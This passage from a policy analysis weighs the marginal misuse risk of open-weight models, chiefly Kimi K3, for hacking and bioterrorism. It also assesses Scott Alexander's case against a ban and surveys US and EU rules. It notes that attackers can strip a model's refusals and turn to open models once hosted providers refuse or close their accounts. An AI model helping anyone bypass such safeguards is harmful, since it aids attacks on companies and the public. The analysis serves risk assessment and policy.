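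The table applies their steps to Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that British and American government testers assessed in July 2026. The threat is a moderately skilled person working alone who wants to break into a company's network and steal its data.

| Step | What to find out | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | One person breaks into a company network |
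| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without the model | Lone attackers already do it with hosted models and older open ones |
| 3. Existing defenses | What already stops them | Updates and network monitoring still work, but account bans don't |
| 4. Marginal risk | How much the model adds to existing means | It completed a simulated attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the best hosted models |
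| 5. Ease of defense | Whether people can cope with the addition | Ordinary security measures help, if organizations adopt them in time |
| 6. Uncertainty | What the answer assumes | The testers measured the model's ability, not a person's success with it |

The evidence is insufficient at step 4. Even the model's success rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 45 percent (a 95 percent interval). The relevant comparison is between what the same person could do with Kimi K3 and what he could do with the best alternative available to him.

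Without Kimi K3, the developer might use a hosted model, which is more capable but may refuse to help, and its provider may close his account. Suppose his chance of success is 10 percent with Kimi K3 and 60 percent with a hosted model, provided the hosted model never refuses and he keeps his account. If there is only a 5 percent chance of that, his overall chance with the hosted model is 3 percent, and using Kimi K3 instead raises it by 7 percentage points. If there is a 50 percent chance, his overall chance with the hosted model is 30 percent, and Kimi K3 is useful only as a backup.

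Nobody has published how often hosted models cooperate with attackers like the novice who broke into 14 companies. He met few refusals, which suggests that the rate used to be high. It may be falling, since OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. If it is, the marginal risk of open models will rise even if the models don't change, because attackers will have more reason to use them when hosted models refuse to help.

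For now, Kimi K3 probably offers little to an attacker with a working hosted account, and more to someone who has lost their account or wants to keep their activity private. A randomized trial could measure the difference by giving people of similar skill either Kimi K3 or the tools they could otherwise get, then counting how many in each group broke into a test network.

### Alexander's change of mind

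Scott Alexander, who attacked OpenAI's plan for openness in 2015, took a neutral position in August 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives two main reasons.

The first is that he was wrong about what openness would give people. In 2015 he assumed that advanced AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone who had them could compete with the leading laboratories. But training turned out to require enormous computing power. He says today's users of an open-weight model "can use it but not improve upon it", and he expects the leading closed models to stay about six months ahead.

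That claim is right about the race between laboratories but too strong about misuse. A single developer can't turn Kimi K3 into the world's best model, but could remove its refusals, give it a web browser and let it run for days. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss suggests that cheap changes like the first two account for much of the added danger in biology.

Alexander's second reason is political. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after the first small one. If criminals use open models for hacking, he expects governments to act after some billions of dollars of damage, long before the internet collapses. He expects something similar with bioterrorism, because AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A campaign that would have killed one person might kill two, and the government would "go into panic mode".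 So he thinks fighting for a ban now would waste political influence that safety advocates need to prevent AI takeover, where the first warning might come too late.

He doesn't think open weights will last, but he is willing to give their supporters a chance because open weights could let people own their AI instead of depending on a few corporations. Breaking Defense (2026) also expects that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would make heavy-handed rules more likely, including restrictions on distributing models, though it treats such rules as a danger to American AI companies.

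### What if nobody attacks in time?

Alexander himself raises the strongest objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is only slightly helpful. The first attempt could then come when the tools are far more dangerous.

We can put rough numbers on this. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective is a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. At one doubling every four months, the pace that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for the abilities of leading models, nine doublings take three years. At one every two months, they take 18 months. If attempts occur independently at a steady rate, the chance that none occurs during that time is:

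| Serious attempts a year worldwide | No attempt in 3 years | No attempt in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (two a decade) | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 5% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 5% |

Nobody knows how quickly AI will make bioterrorists more effective, and it may never make them a thousand times more effective. But the table shows how much Alexander's case depends on his reply that attempts will become more frequent as they become deadlier. At two attempts a decade, the warning he is counting on would probably not arrive in either period, but with ten times as many attempts, it almost certainly would.

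An attempt also has to alarm people. The median number of deaths in bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero, which Alexander finds encouraging. Doubling the effectiveness of such attacks would leave that median at zero, so the change could easily go unnoticed. Investigators would also have to find out that the attacker had used an AI model, and which one, which could be hard if he ran it at home.

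The government then needs time to act. The new US policy on DNA orders takes about 11 months to come fully into effect. If effectiveness doubles every four months, a rule prompted by an attack at twice today's level would, with a similar delay, begin to work at about 13 times today's level. The rule couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded, and an American rule wouldn't bind Chinese publishers.

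Alexander's second reply is that hacking alone will be enough to get people's attention. He may be right, but events in 2026 have so far only partly supported him. The year's most prominent hack came from an unreleased OpenAI model, so it gave governments no obvious reason to restrict open weights. Governments might also respond to hacking with rules that cover only hacking. Washington's plan for reviewing new models, described below, selects them by their cyber abilities, so it could miss a model that was dangerous only in biology.

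Specialists on terrorism mostly expect gradual change, which favors Alexander. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable, adaptable tools. That preference could eventually lead them to open-weight models, which are free to download. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that such models will cause many of the risks short of human extinction but get less scrutiny than large laboratories' products.

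On October 15, 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. The paper starts from the premise that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack has already happened and examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have led to it. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may occur. But Alexander is relying on a minor attack to come first, so even a correct prediction about the first major one could come true too late for his plan.

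### Where US and EU policy stands

By late November 2026, the US government had neither banned open-weight models nor required tests before their release. In June President Trump signed an order that allows the government to access certain models in the 30 days before release. On August 4 the White House showed leading AI companies how the reviews would work. The reviews are voluntary and cover closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The government left out American open-weight models, though it may add them if their abilities jump. The White House had no plans to publish the review framework, according to Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026).

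The reviews cover models that a company can still withdraw and leave out those it can't, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if the main concern were releases that can't be undone. The choice makes more sense if the aim is to see the most capable models first, since those are closed. A government that tests the leading closed models also learns roughly what open ones may be able to do several months later.

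Chinese open-weight models have caused more concern in Washington, mostly about competition and dependence on China. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of October, the government had not added their developers to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over claims that they had distilled American models. Officials have since discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Hindustan Times). The plan would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which runs customer service partly on Alibaba's Qwen. Disclosure would be useful to Airbnb's customers, but an attacker who runs Qwen at home has no reason to disclose it.

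On November 16, the administration also restricted remote access to advanced American chips, as the Associated Press reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The rules are meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train their best models. If they work, they could delay the next leading open-weight model, but they would not affect those already published.

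The European Union has gone further, at least on paper. Its AI Act has applied to providers of *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but the Commission still gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on August 2, as scheduled.

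The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose what it calls *systemic risk*, in which case all the requirements apply. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). European law therefore bases the heavier duties on a model's risk, as Amodei and Seger both recommend, rather than on whether its weights are public.

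The EU has only begun to use these powers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. They included questions about security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. A provider that hosts its model can answer the question about monitoring by describing how it watches accounts. A publisher of open weights can monitor public reports and the modified versions that people upload, but it can't see what someone does with a private copy.
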